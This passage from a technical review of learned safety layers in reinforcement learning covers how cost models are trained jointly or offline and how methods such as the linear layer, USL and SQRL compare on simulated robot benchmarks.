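For the cost model, the buffer must contain the action that the system executed. If it contained the proposal instead, the layer's successful corrections would make unsafe proposals look safe in the data. In the earlier example, the signal is 0.85, the layer changes (0.8, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.1), and the signal rises to 0.90. Recording the proposal would pair (0.8, 0.4) with a rise of only 0.05, which exactly fits sensitivities of (0.05, 0.025), a quarter of the true ones. A model with those sensitivities would predict 0.90 for the same proposal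 next time, so the layer would leave it unchanged and the signal would rise to 1.05.

The task policy may need to learn from the action it proposed, even when a different action was executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues record both actions. They use the executed action to train the cost critic and the recovery policy, which takes over when the critic predicts danger. They train the task policy on its own proposal, paired with the reward that followed. Without this relabelling, the task policy could keep proposing the same unsafe action, because its training data would not include the result of proposing it. When they removed the relabelling in a simulated block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded.

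The Bellman target in step 5 can use either the policy's raw proposal in the next state or the layer's corrected action. Zhang and colleagues use the raw proposal. In the ledge example, suppose the policy still proposes the second step but the layer always blocks it. The robot never falls, yet the critic assigns 0.9 to the first step, so the layer blocks that as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues evaluate the task policy and the recovery policy as one combined policy, which would give the correct value of 0. Using the raw proposal usually makes the layer too cautious, but the difference between the two targets should shrink as the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

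### Better data and early violations

The main advantage of joint training is that the cost model learns from data collected under the current policy. In the earlier server-room example, the log covered only fan speeds near 40 per cent, but the new policy soon produced readings at 0 and 80 per cent. If the sensors are accurate and the model has a drift term, those two readings are enough to recover the drift and the true sensitivity.

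The drawback of joint training is that the cost model and the policy are both at their worst at the start. A critic with no earlier data has to be trained on violations before it can predict them. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the linear layer jointly with the policy because they were concerned about distribution shift. They gave its model a warm-up period, apparently the first fifth of training, since an untrained model would make wrong corrections. The policy presumably ran without protection during that period.

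*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm designed to keep the cost of exploration within a budget. COX-Q shifts exploratory actions towards higher estimated reward, but shortens any shift that would take the estimated total cost over the budget. For example, if the budget is 10, the current estimate is 9 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of shift, the algorithm moves the action by at most 0.25 units. If the estimate is over the budget, it searches for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost. It normally also reduces the maximum shift when the cost of recent experience has been too high.

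This worked well in simulated running tasks with a speed limit, where the cost signal is immediate and frequent. Training cost stayed near or below the budget, especially in the middle and later parts of training. In navigation tasks, where costs arise only from occasional contact with hazards, the critic underestimated cost early on, and the policy went over the budget in both training and testing. This happened even though the algorithm used a deliberately high cost estimate to update the policy. Removing the cost-bounded exploration made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the biased critic is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. The ledge example suggests one reason, which is that cost estimates can't start to rise until a violation has happened, and the increase then spreads back to earlier states one update at a time.

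Over about half a million training steps in simulated driving tasks, COX-Q collided or left the road 1,665 times when overtaking, 1,123 times at an intersection and 1,794 times at a T-junction. Optimistic exploration without the cost bound caused two to three times as many of these failures. CAL, which does not use optimistic exploration, had fewer than COX-Q in all three tasks, but its final policies collided about twice as often as COX-Q's in tests. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per task, so small differences mean little. The totals are still far too high for training on a real road.

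Once the layer works, it also prevents the collection of some of the data it needs, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been safe. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the action goes through, and any violation that follows can be used to correct the estimate. If the critic overestimates the cost, the layer keeps blocking the action, and the estimate may never change unless experience with similar actions lowers it. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) address this during pretraining by choosing actions whose estimated failure probability is just below the threshold. The outcomes show where the critic has misplaced the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

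Training a policy for reward favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, as described earlier. An old policy's behaviour can also distort the critic's estimates. Srinivasan and colleagues use the next action from the recorded data in their Bellman target, so if half the recorded robots at the ledge stepped over it and half stopped, the first step gets a value of 0.45, even if the current policy always stops. They therefore train the critic on a small, separate buffer of recent episodes, in which the critic has already filtered the actions. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the next action from the current policy instead.

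### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues designed the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) around the idea that a correction works best if the proposal is already nearly safe. It has two stages. In the first, the algorithm trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\kappa\,\max\big\{0,\ Q_C(s,\pi(s))-\delta\big\}\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the critic for reward and $\kappa$ is a fixed weight, set to 5. The penalty applies only when the estimated future cost exceeds $\delta$. It grows in proportion to the excess, so a large enough $\kappa$ makes any excess a bad bargain. If one extra unit of future cost could never buy more than 3 units of reward, for example, a weight of 5 would keep the best policy within the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem if it is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.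 Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and in very dangerous states it may be unbounded, so the policy can still propose unsafe actions.

The second stage corrects those proposals by gradient descent on the predicted excess:

$$a^{k+1}=a^k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\max\big\{0,\ Q_C(s,a^k)-\delta\big\}.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the largest entry of the gradient in absolute value, so no setting moves by more than $\eta=0.05$ in one iteration. The procedure stops changing the action once the prediction is within the limit, and runs for at most 20 iterations.

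Suppose the predicted cost is 0.20, the limit is 0.10, and the cost rises by 0.4 per unit of the first setting and 0.1 per unit of the second. Each iteration lowers the first setting by 0.05 and the second by 0.0125, which reduces the predicted cost by about 0.021. After five iterations the prediction is about 0.094, below the limit. In a task called SpeedLimit, five iterations were also enough for most steps.

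This is close to the gradient search that Dalal and colleagues abandoned, but starting from a nearly safe proposal makes the search less likely to fail. With the extra computation, each action takes about 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop computer, five times as long as an unprotected policy takes. That could matter on a fast robot but not in a plant that changes its settings every five minutes.

In SpeedLimit, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost at each step above a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues trained it with each stage alone and with both:

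| Version | Reward per episode | Steps with a cost, final policy | Steps with a cost, all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 1,382 | 95.34% | 62.56% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.87% | 13.25% |
| Penalised policy only | 1,016 | 5.05% | 2.53% |
| Both stages | 966 | 0.63% | 0.63% |

The correction alone did badly, and its results varied widely between runs. An unconstrained robot is over the limit nearly all the time, so its proposed actions are far from the safe region. Twenty iterations, each changing a setting by up to 0.05, can move it from 1 to 0 but no further, and the critic's gradient may point the wrong way at that distance. The unpenalised objective also doesn't train the policy to propose safer actions. The penalised policy prevented most of the violations, and the correction removed most of those that were left.

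The stages were more evenly matched in a task where a quadrotor follows a circular path inside a permitted area. The cost rate fell from 24.20 per cent without a safety method to 0.62 per cent with the correction alone, 0.49 per cent with the penalised policy alone and 0.09 per cent with both. The correction alone earned a reward of 212, compared with about 242 for the two versions with the penalised policy. The paper's main comparison gives cost rates about twice as high for this task, both without a safety method and with both stages, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Even with both stages, more than 5 per cent of all training steps incurred a cost.

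### Pretraining first, then updating

One way to avoid a bad start is to train the critic where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation, before the policy has to be safe. SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, does this in the first of its two phases, training a policy and a critic together. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a later failure. The safety layer samples several actions from the policy, discards those with an estimate above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

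In the second phase, the policy learns a harder task with the same filter, and an extra term in its objective discourages it from proposing actions that the filter would reject. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety layer as adapting in parallel with the policy, but their algorithm for this phase updates only the policy and two multipliers, leaving the pretrained critic unchanged. SQRL therefore trains the critic and policy together only in the first phase, before failures count.

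They tested the critic on a simulated four-legged robot that first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. With the critic, the robot fell in about 5 per cent of episodes during the second phase. A policy with the same pretraining but no critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge, the failure rate was 1 per cent. When the threshold permitted a failure probability of 0.05, the agent went the long way round, and at 0.2 it took the bridge.

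Keeping the critic fixed had a drawback in a third task, where a simulated robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pretraining. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method tested, but it performed worse than with the unconstrained policy because the filter was too cautious for the new task. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the pretraining data cover every state and action met in the second phase, which is the assumption that a policy learning something new is most likely to violate.

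Thananjeyan and colleagues keep updating the critic and the recovery policy throughout. In the block-lifting task, removing these updates did much less harm than removing the pretraining. Like the SQRL results, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from training the critic before the policy starts. But the task and the dynamics didn't change between pretraining and learning, so the critic had less need to adapt than it would in a plant that drifts.

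Some violations would also have occurred even with better updates. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted danger but the recovery failed. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned dynamics model did much better than one trained directly on the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

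Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from further training. They give no figures, but the result is unsurprising for their tasks. The model predicts only the next reading, so the correct prediction for a given state and action doesn't depend on the policy. Random actions from random starting points had already covered the states and actions that the policy would visit, and the dynamics stayed the same. The pretrained layer also had no violations in evaluation, so further training could hardly have improved on it. These reasons don't apply to a narrow industrial log or to a cost critic.

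More recent evidence for continued updates comes from SRPL, a method that doesn't correct actions. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how many steps remain until the next unsafe state. If an episode reaches an unsafe state at step 30, the state at step 28 gets the label 2. The model outputs a probability for each range of steps, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs.

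In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, adding SRPL to CPO reduced the number of drops during training from about 6,700 to 4,800 and raised reward from about 4,150 to 7,180. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9 to 47 per cent, while the total cost accumulated during training fell by about a quarter. SRPL made training safer, but the hand still dropped the pen thousands of times.

Mani and colleagues also compared ways of training the model, which bears on the moving-target problem. Giving the policy an estimate of its own current chance of failure, much like a cost critic's output, did not help. Predicting the number of steps to failure from the current policy's episodes did help, and including data from past policies helped more. They attribute the difference to wider coverage and to inputs that fluctuate less when the policy changes. Including past data reduces the model's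 dependence on the current policy but does not remove it, because the labels still depend on how the recorded policies behaved and, with some algorithms, the buffer discards data from older policies. The dependence is harder to avoid for a layer that has to judge what the current policy will do next.

They then moved the model from one navigation task to another. A frozen model helped a new policy learn faster than CPO without one, but a model trained from scratch on the new task gave better final performance. Fine-tuning the old model matched that final performance and met the cost limit sooner. For an operator with a usable log, this suggests pretraining the model and then updating it, at least when the new conditions differ from the logged ones.

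### Gradients through the correction

The learning algorithm can treat the layer's corrections in two ways. It can count the layer as part of the environment, so that the policy proposes an action and learns from what follows. Or it can count the layer as the last part of the policy and pass gradients through the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for layers whose safe sets are convex and guaranteed to be correct.

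Both have a problem called *action aliasing*, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. In the running example, the layer changes (0.6, 0.3), (0.8, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.5) all to (0.2, 0.1). All three proposals earn the same reward, so the reward does not indicate that the first is closest to being safe.

If gradients pass through the linear correction, the loss of information is easy to calculate. While one constraint is active, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is

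$$\frac{\partial a_{\text{exec}}}{\partial a}=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g^\top g}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero, so the policy gets no gradient in the direction of the layer's correction. If the policy controls two settings, it can still learn to move along the boundary, but if it controls only one, such as a single fan speed, the whole derivative is zero and it learns nothing from a corrected action.

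If the layer counts as part of the environment, the same loss of gradient appears in the reward critic. A perfect critic would assign equal value to the three proposals, so its gradient along $g$ would also be zero. A real critic's errors may make this gradient nonzero and move the policy, sometimes in a useful direction. This may be why Markgraf and colleagues found aliasing less harmful when the layer was treated as part of the environment.

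The best achievable value is provably the same in both versions. For some algorithms with random policies, including A2C, the updates are also identical. The choice between the versions matters for deterministic policies, such as those that DDPG trains.

A penalty on the size of the correction restores the missing information. In the environment version, $w\lVert a-a_{\text{exec}}\rVert^2$ is usually subtracted from the reward. The squared distance is 0.20 for (0.6, 0.3), 0.45 for (0.8, 0.4) and 0.80 for (1.0, 0.5), so the penalty pushes the policy towards the safe set. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's estimates also include penalties for later corrections. When gradients pass through the layer, a reward penalty can't fix the zero derivative, so researchers add a separate term to the policy's objective. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates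 future penalties from the raw proposal. With suitable penalties, passing gradients through the layer matched or beat the environment version in a range of tasks.

USL avoids the problem in a similar way. Its policy update evaluates the raw proposal and doesn't pass gradients through the correction iterations. The cost penalty is active exactly when the critic predicts excess cost, so blocked proposals still produce a gradient towards lower cost.

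A learned layer adds two difficulties that the comparison leaves out. If the learned sensitivities are wrong, the layer's derivative removes the wrong direction from the policy's gradient. If the algorithm treats a jointly trained layer as part of the environment, the environment changes with every update. The same proposed action might then receive a large correction at one point in training and none later, while the replay buffer still pairs it with the old result. Pretraining the cost model and updating it slowly would reduce both problems, although none of these experiments tests that directly.

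A policy that has learned from its corrections should need fewer of them. Cesareo and colleagues tested this by switching off their quadrotor layer after training, both on the training path described earlier and on a circular path that the policy had never seen. On the circular path, the average sideways error with the layer off was about 0.04 metres, practically the same as with it on, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained without the layer. The policy had apparently learned to propose torques that needed little correction. They describe the behaviour as safer but report no count of tilt violations with the layer off on either path. Their constraints also came from known physics, so the policy did not have to adapt to the changing corrections of a cost model that is still learning.

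## How learned safety layers perform in benchmark comparisons

Dalal and colleagues' linear layer prevented every violation in their own evaluation episodes, but it did much worse when other groups tested it. The two main comparisons are SafeRL-Kit, from 2022, and GUARD, with results from 2024. Both test the linear layer alongside USL, which corrects actions using a critic that estimates long-run cost.

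### SafeRL-Kit

Zhang and colleagues built SafeRL-Kit to run several safety methods on the same base algorithm, TD3, an improved version of DDPG. They trained each method with five random seeds on six simulated tasks. The cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the aim is a final policy that takes no unsafe steps. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps in test episodes after training, for five of the tasks.

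| Task | Linear layer | USL | TD3 without a safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit (four-legged robot) | 12.73 | 0.63 | 95.34 |
| Stabilization (cart-pole) | 6.98 | 0.00 | 12.89 |
| PathTracking (quadrotor) | 18.79 | 0.17 | 48.40 |
| PandaPush (robot arm) | 6.28 | 0.17 | 12.56 |
| SafeDriving (car in traffic) | 2.59 | 0.85 | 3.81 |

In the sixth task, where a point mass moves to a goal past hazards, the linear layer had a cost rate of 5.17 per cent, compared with 5.41 per cent for TD3. The layer lowered the cost rate in all six tasks, by between 4 and 87 per cent. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which learns a separate penalty weight for each state and never corrects an action, had a lower cost rate than the linear layer in every task.

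The PandaPush figure may be a copying error. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts one penalty weight during training, has the same rate and margin of error in that task (6.28 ± 4.44), although the two methods' training costs differ.

The next table gives the reward per test episode and the percentage of unsafe steps over all of training.

| Task | Reward: linear | Reward: USL | Reward: TD3 | Training cost: linear | Training cost: USL | Training cost: TD3 |
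|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 936 | 966 | 1,382 | 8.00 | 0.63 | 62.56 |
| Stabilization | 223 | 228 | 238 | 18.27 | 1.77 | 20.01 |
| PathTracking | 206 | 242 | 249 | 39.44 | 5.36 | 42.22 |
| PandaPush | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 12.89 | 1.56 | 12.35 |
| SafeDriving | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 3.96 | 1.30 | 6.22 |

The linear layer never earned more reward than USL. In SpeedLimit both earned about 30 per cent less than TD3, which earned its reward by speeding. In PandaPush both earned more than TD3, probably because an obstacle blocks the best path and a policy that ignores it rarely gets the cube to its destination.

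During training, the linear layer hardly reduced the cost in three of the five tasks. This is partly because it had an unprotected warm-up, which USL didn't have, but the warm-up can't explain most of the cost. If the layer had prevented every violation after the warm-up, its training cost in PathTracking would have been about 8 per cent instead of 39, or roughly a fifth of TD3's.

The linear layer did have an advantage in speed. It took 0.8 milliseconds to choose an action, about a third of USL's time.

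*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, compared the linear layer with a policy trained with USL's fixed penalty but without a correction step. In a simulated race-car task with a speed limit, the car exceeded the limit on about 76 of 500 steps per episode with the linear layer and about 5 with the penalised policy, which also earned slightly more reward. The paper's driving results appear to come from the same runs as those in the six-task comparison, so they aren't independent confirmation.

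### Linearity and foresight

Zhang and colleagues say the linear layer performs poorly because its linear approximation of the cost is inaccurate and because it corrects for only the next step, so it misses later danger. Both explanations are plausible, but the main comparison can't confirm either because USL also trains its policy to avoid cost.

The correction-only version of USL provides a rough test of whether the linear layer's main problems were its linearity and short horizon. If they were, the USL version should have done better, because its critic was nonlinear and estimated costs many steps ahead. It did do better in PathTracking, with a cost rate of 0.62 per cent compared with 18.79 per cent for the linear layer, a gap far larger than the mismatch between the paper's two sets of figures for that task. In SpeedLimit it did worse, with a cost rate of 38.87 per cent compared with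 12.73 per cent.

USL did not beat the linear layer on SpeedLimit, even though its critic is nonlinear and predicts further ahead. This may be because USL can correct an action only to a limited extent, while the linear formula can move a setting from one end of its range to the other.

The evidence on foresight is better, because the cart-pole test in which USL failed with a one-step lookahead changed nothing but the cost threshold.

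### What a binary cost does to the linear layer

The diagnosis leaves out the type of cost signal. Dalal and colleagues' layer used distances to walls, which shrink gradually as the danger grows, whereas SafeRL-Kit's cost stays at 0 until a violation and then jumps to 1.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single acceleration setting between −1 and 1. Suppose the current step is safe and the next will be unsafe if the setting is above 0.3. The current cost is 0, so the linear model predicts $\hat g a$. If the actions in the training data are spread evenly over the range, least squares gives

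$$\hat g=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}=\frac{(1-0.3^2)/4}{1/3}\approx0.68.$$

SafeRL-Kit limits the predicted cost to 0.1, so the layer allows settings up to $0.1/0.68\approx0.15$. This blocks all unsafe actions but also some safe ones.

Suppose the robot is moving faster, so that any setting above −0.3 makes the next step unsafe. The formula uses only the square of the threshold, so the sensitivity is again 0.68 and the layer still allows everything up to 0.15. Every setting between −0.3 and 0.15 therefore passes the check but breaks the limit. Once the limit is broken, the current cost is 1 and the check requires $\hat g a\le-0.9$. This means a setting of about −1.3, which is out of range, so the layer brakes as hard as it can even if gentle braking would be enough.

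Slack helped compensate for the original layer's missing drift term, but it has no effect when the cost is binary. A binary cost stays at 0 until the violation occurs, so lowering the limit from 1 to 0.1 doesn't give an earlier warning.

Zhang and colleagues chose the binary cost because a smooth signal has to be designed for each task. Their comparison is useful to an operator whose only training signal is a binary alarm, but it is not a fair test of the layer as Dalal and colleagues designed it. In SpeedLimit, a smooth signal was readily available because the robot's observations included its velocity.

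### GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares eight algorithms built on TRPO, a method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The 2024 version reports results for 45 test suites. Nine robots each have four tasks, which are to reach goals, push a ball, chase moving targets and defend an area. Each robot performs all four among eight static hazards and repeats one with "ghosts", hazards that move towards the robot. Each result is an average over only two random seeds.

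For the linear layer and USL, the first third of training (about 2 million steps in a standard run of 6 million) was a warm-up using ordinary TRPO with no protection. The cost models were pretrained on data from this phase, so they learned from a policy being trained to maximize reward rather than from random actions or an old controller's log. USL's critic also continued training after the warm-up.

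The table shows results for five robots on the goal task with static hazards. Cost is the total per episode at the end of training. TRPO-Lagrangian has no safety layer and adjusts a penalty weight until the policy meets the cost limit.

| Robot | Cost: TRPO | Cost: TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost: linear layer | Cost: USL | Reward: TRPO | Reward: linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.68 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
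| Arm3 (three joints) | 23.86 | 2.14 | 0.48 | 8.68 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Point | 7.46 | 2.50 | 3.52 | 7.00 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Walker (two legs) | 9.81 | 3.37 | 12.74 | 9.95 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Ant (four legs) | 7.97 | 2.80 | 45.98 | 9.22 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The linear layer worked very well on the Drone and Arm3, although it gave up much of the reward. On the Ant, it had nearly six times the cost and less than half the reward of an agent with no protection. Ghosts made little difference to this pattern.

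Zhao and colleagues conclude that linearisation suits low-dimensional robots and fails where the dynamics are highly nonlinear. That fits the Ant, which has eight joint torques, but dimension can't fully explain the results, because the Swimmer has only two torques and the linear layer still increased its cost from 7.0 to 9.3 in the chase task. Drift may also matter, since the linear model assumes that a zero action changes nothing. The Drone in GUARD comes closer to meeting that assumption because its propellers balance gravity when the action is zero.

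A bad model that left most actions alone would produce about the same cost as no layer. The layer raised the cost sixfold, so its corrections must have caused violations. Perhaps the changed torques disrupted the Ant's gait and left it stuck inside hazards, where costs add up, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

The low final cost on Arm3 also excludes the high costs early in training. Over all of training, the average cost per step with the linear layer was 0.0115, about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.0057. TRPO without protection averaged 0.0293, so the warm-up alone could account for roughly 0.01 of the linear layer's average.

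### GUARD's two rankings

GUARD's first summary says the layered methods reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO (a variant of CPO) and the Lagrangian methods. A few pages later, GUARD ranks the Lagrangian methods first for safety, the CPO-based methods second and the layered methods last.

The full result tables support the later ranking. The linear layer had a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in only 8 of the 45 suites (all five with the Drone, two with Arm3 and one with the Humanoid). It had a higher final cost than unprotected TRPO in 15 suites. USL had a lower final cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in three suites, all with the Drone, and a higher final cost than unprotected TRPO in 15.

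The first summary and the later ranking probably contradict each other because they are based on different selections of results. The first summary accompanies plots of eight suites and would fairly describe the Drone results. The later ranking is based on four suites with the Point and Ant robots, and the linear layer's failure on the Ant strongly affects it.

The later ranking also averages the linear layer and USL together, which can be misleading. On the Ant with static hazards, the linear layer's cost was 5.8 times TRPO's, while USL's was 1.2 times TRPO's. Because of the same averaging, GUARD describes layered methods as good at both reward and safety on the arms. But neither method did well on both on Arm3 in the goal task. USL earned a reward of 15.7 with a cost of 8.68, while the linear layer earned 4.2 with a cost of 0.48.

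USL's results are the most surprising in GUARD, given how well it did in SafeRL-Kit. The likely reason is that GUARD tested USL's correction without the penalty in the policy's objective. GUARD's description and settings cover only the correction, which on its own also did much worse than the full method in SafeRL-Kit's SpeedLimit task. If so, GUARD compares two kinds of correction applied to policies trained only for reward. The linear layer had a lower final cost than USL in 30 of the 45 suites, including all ten with the Drone or Arm3, but usually not with the Ant or Walker.

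### Five differences at once

The disappointing benchmark results often come from conditions very different from those of the original experiment. The table lists the differences most likely to matter.

| | Original linear layer | Linear layer in SafeRL-Kit | USL in SafeRL-Kit | Linear layer in GUARD | USL in GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Distance to a wall | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Cost for entering a hazard | Cost for entering a hazard |
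| Model predicts | Next reading | Next cost | Future cost | Next cost | Future cost |
| First data | Random actions | Policy in training | Policy in training | Unprotected policy | Unprotected policy |
| Unprotected warm-up | None, but separate logging | One fifth of training | None | One third of training | One third of training |
| Policy penalised for cost | No | No | Yes | No | Apparently not |

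In SafeRL-Kit, USL and the linear layer differ in model form, how far ahead they predict, warm-up and policy objective. In GUARD, the two corrections use the same signal and warm-up data but differ in model form and how far ahead they predict. GUARD's test of "linearisation" therefore also tests the effect of predicting one step ahead instead of many.

The effect of distribution shift is even harder to isolate. SafeRL-Kit did not include a version of the linear layer with a pretrained model. GUARD pretrained its models on warm-up data, but the policy then kept changing while the layer altered its actions. A poor result in either benchmark could come from distribution shift, a model that couldn't represent the cost, or a signal that gave the model too little to learn from.

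Another difference is how the policy learns from corrections. Neither benchmark's settings for the linear layer include a penalty on the size of corrections, which Markgraf and colleagues call a common remedy for action aliasing. In an earlier survey, some of GUARD's researchers (Zhao and colleagues) warn that a safety layer distorts the reward signal and makes it hard for the underlying policy to improve. This may explain some of the lost reward.

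### Newer evaluations

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and newer ones don't necessarily replace them. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, compares PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with several safe variants and a related method, P3O. None of these methods uses a learned safety layer. A PPO variant that adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller met the cost limits most consistently.

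Learned layers still appear in studies of individual methods. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety filter with a learned model that corrects errors in the filter's predictions. The framework outperformed other safe learning methods at simulated road junctions without traffic lights, in both ordinary and unfamiliar traffic. But it also trains the policy to avoid rare bad outcomes and makes the filter stricter when the policy is uncertain, so its better performance can't be attributed to the learned correction alone.

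Studies that change one part of a layer at a time are more useful for explaining the older results. The four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* learned from binary labels, like the policies in SafeRL-Kit, but each label covers several steps ahead, so the critic gets warning examples from before a failure. In tests with different horizons, the layer caught delayed failures better with a longer horizon, but a longer horizon is harder to train with and can make the layer too cautious in changed conditions. This supports Zhang and colleagues' point about foresight and suggests that binary labels can work if the model suits them.

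The safety filter in *FAITH* (2026) normally learns partly from episodes run by a backup policy. When the researchers replaced those episodes with ones from the task policy running under the filter, safety fell. They suggest that the filter's critic was then evaluating actions unlike those in its data. If so, data from the current policy isn't always best for training a safety layer, because the filtered policy's episodes may rarely include recoveries.

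*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a policy needs to train with a safety layer. It compared three cases in an aerobatic quadrotor task: a policy trained and tested with a projection layer, the same policy tested without the layer, and an unconstrained policy with the layer added only for testing. The layer could enforce safety even when added only for testing, but the policy performed well within the limits only if it had trained with the layer. The policy trained with the layer had not learned to satisfy the safety constraint on its own, so it still needed the layer during testing. This result is less encouraging than that of Cesareo and colleagues, whose quadrotor tracked its path about as well with the layer off.

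### A comparison that would isolate joint training

None of these experiments shows how much joint training itself contributes. A suitable test would start with one cost model, fitted to one log, and copy it into three otherwise identical systems:

- The first keeps the model fixed.
- The second updates it on the new policy's experience.
- The third updates it equally often, on the same number of additional transitions from the old controller.

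The third system is needed because an updated model could improve just from more data and more training. If the second system did better than the third, the advantage would come from data on the new policy's own states and actions. All three should use the same smooth safety signal, slack, policy algorithm and random seeds, and violations should be counted from the first live step.

The experiment would also need at least two logs, one with varied actions and one from a conventional controller that rarely changes its settings. With Dalal and colleagues' varied log, further training had little left to improve. Repeating the test with a cost critic instead of the one-step model would show how much more important updating becomes when the correct prediction changes with the policy.

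## Cautious cost models for fixed datasets

Joint training requires collecting new experience, which is sometimes not allowed. A hospital has records of what its doctors prescribed, but it can't let a half-trained policy treat patients. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that a policy that generalises too far beyond clinical expertise may recommend harmful treatments. In such cases the cost model must be trained entirely on logged data, and nothing corrects its errors before the policy goes into use.

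### How one wrong estimate spreads backwards

A cost critic's Bellman target includes $Q_C(s',\pi(s'))$, the critic's own estimate of the cost of taking the new policy's action $\pi(s')$ in the next state $s'$. The log records the immediate cost and $s'$, but it may contain no example of that action in that state. In that case the critic's estimate is extrapolated from other data, and the update still uses it as if it had been measured.

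Suppose a robot has to decide whether to step onto an icy slope that ends at a ledge. Once on the slope it can't stop, and falling off the ledge costs 1. At the edge, the logged robots all leaned back and fell, so the critic has correctly learned a cost of 1 for leaning back. The new policy would turn sideways instead. That wouldn't help either, but no logged robot tried it, and the network guesses a cost of 0.2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the guess spreads like this:

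| Decision | True future cost | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn sideways at the edge | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slide, one step before the edge | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Slide, two steps before the edge | 0.81 | 0.162 |
| Step onto the slope | 0.729 | 0.146 |

A layer that blocks estimated costs above 0.3 would let the robot step onto the slope. Even thousands of logged steps onto the slope wouldn't help, because their cost estimates all rely on the same guess. Discounting shrinks the error slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.8 still adds about 0.48 to the error in the estimate fifty steps earlier.

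If a cost model underestimates the risk of turning sideways, a robot training on a live system would try it, fall, and raise the estimated cost to 1. *Guiding Offline Reinforcement Learning Using a Safety Expert* points out that offline training has no such corrective feedback, which makes risky choices more likely in states the dataset barely covers. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* notes that searching all possible actions for the lowest estimated cost makes this worse, because the search includes actions outside the data.

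### Four remedies

One remedy is to raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. If the states and actions are few enough to count, the critic can use

$$Q_C(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)+1}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains the pair. With $\beta=1$, turning sideways at the edge gets an estimate of 1.2, and the layer keeps the robot off the slope. An action with 10,000 examples gets only 0.01 extra. Amani and Yang, in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, apply pessimism to a problem in which the cost function itself is unknown.

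In continuous spaces there is nothing to count, and the penalty is harder to get right. CPQ, an offline algorithm that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, can earn too little reward or exceed the cost limit. In the comparison in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, CPQ met the cost limit in all nine driving tasks, but its average normalised reward was −0.06, which is lower than that of the worst episode in the data. In nine navigation and running tasks, its cost averaged 11.5 times the limit. CPQ has other components, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these results.

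The critic can also learn only from logged actions. It still needs to know how safe a state is under good behaviour, and averaging over the logged actions would give the safety of the old controller instead. *Expectile regression* is a compromise between the average and the minimum. It fits a state value $V(s)$ by minimising

$$\big|\omega-\mathbb{1}[Q_C(s,a)>V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2$$

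over the logged actions, with $\omega$ between 0.5 and 1. At $\omega=0.9$, a value that is too high for an action counts nine times as much as one that is too low. If half the logged robots at an ordinary ledge stopped, with cost 0, and half stepped over, with cost 1, the average is 0.5 but the expectile is 0.1. On the icy slope, the only logged action at the edge has a cost of 1, so the value is 1, and the update never asks about turning sideways.

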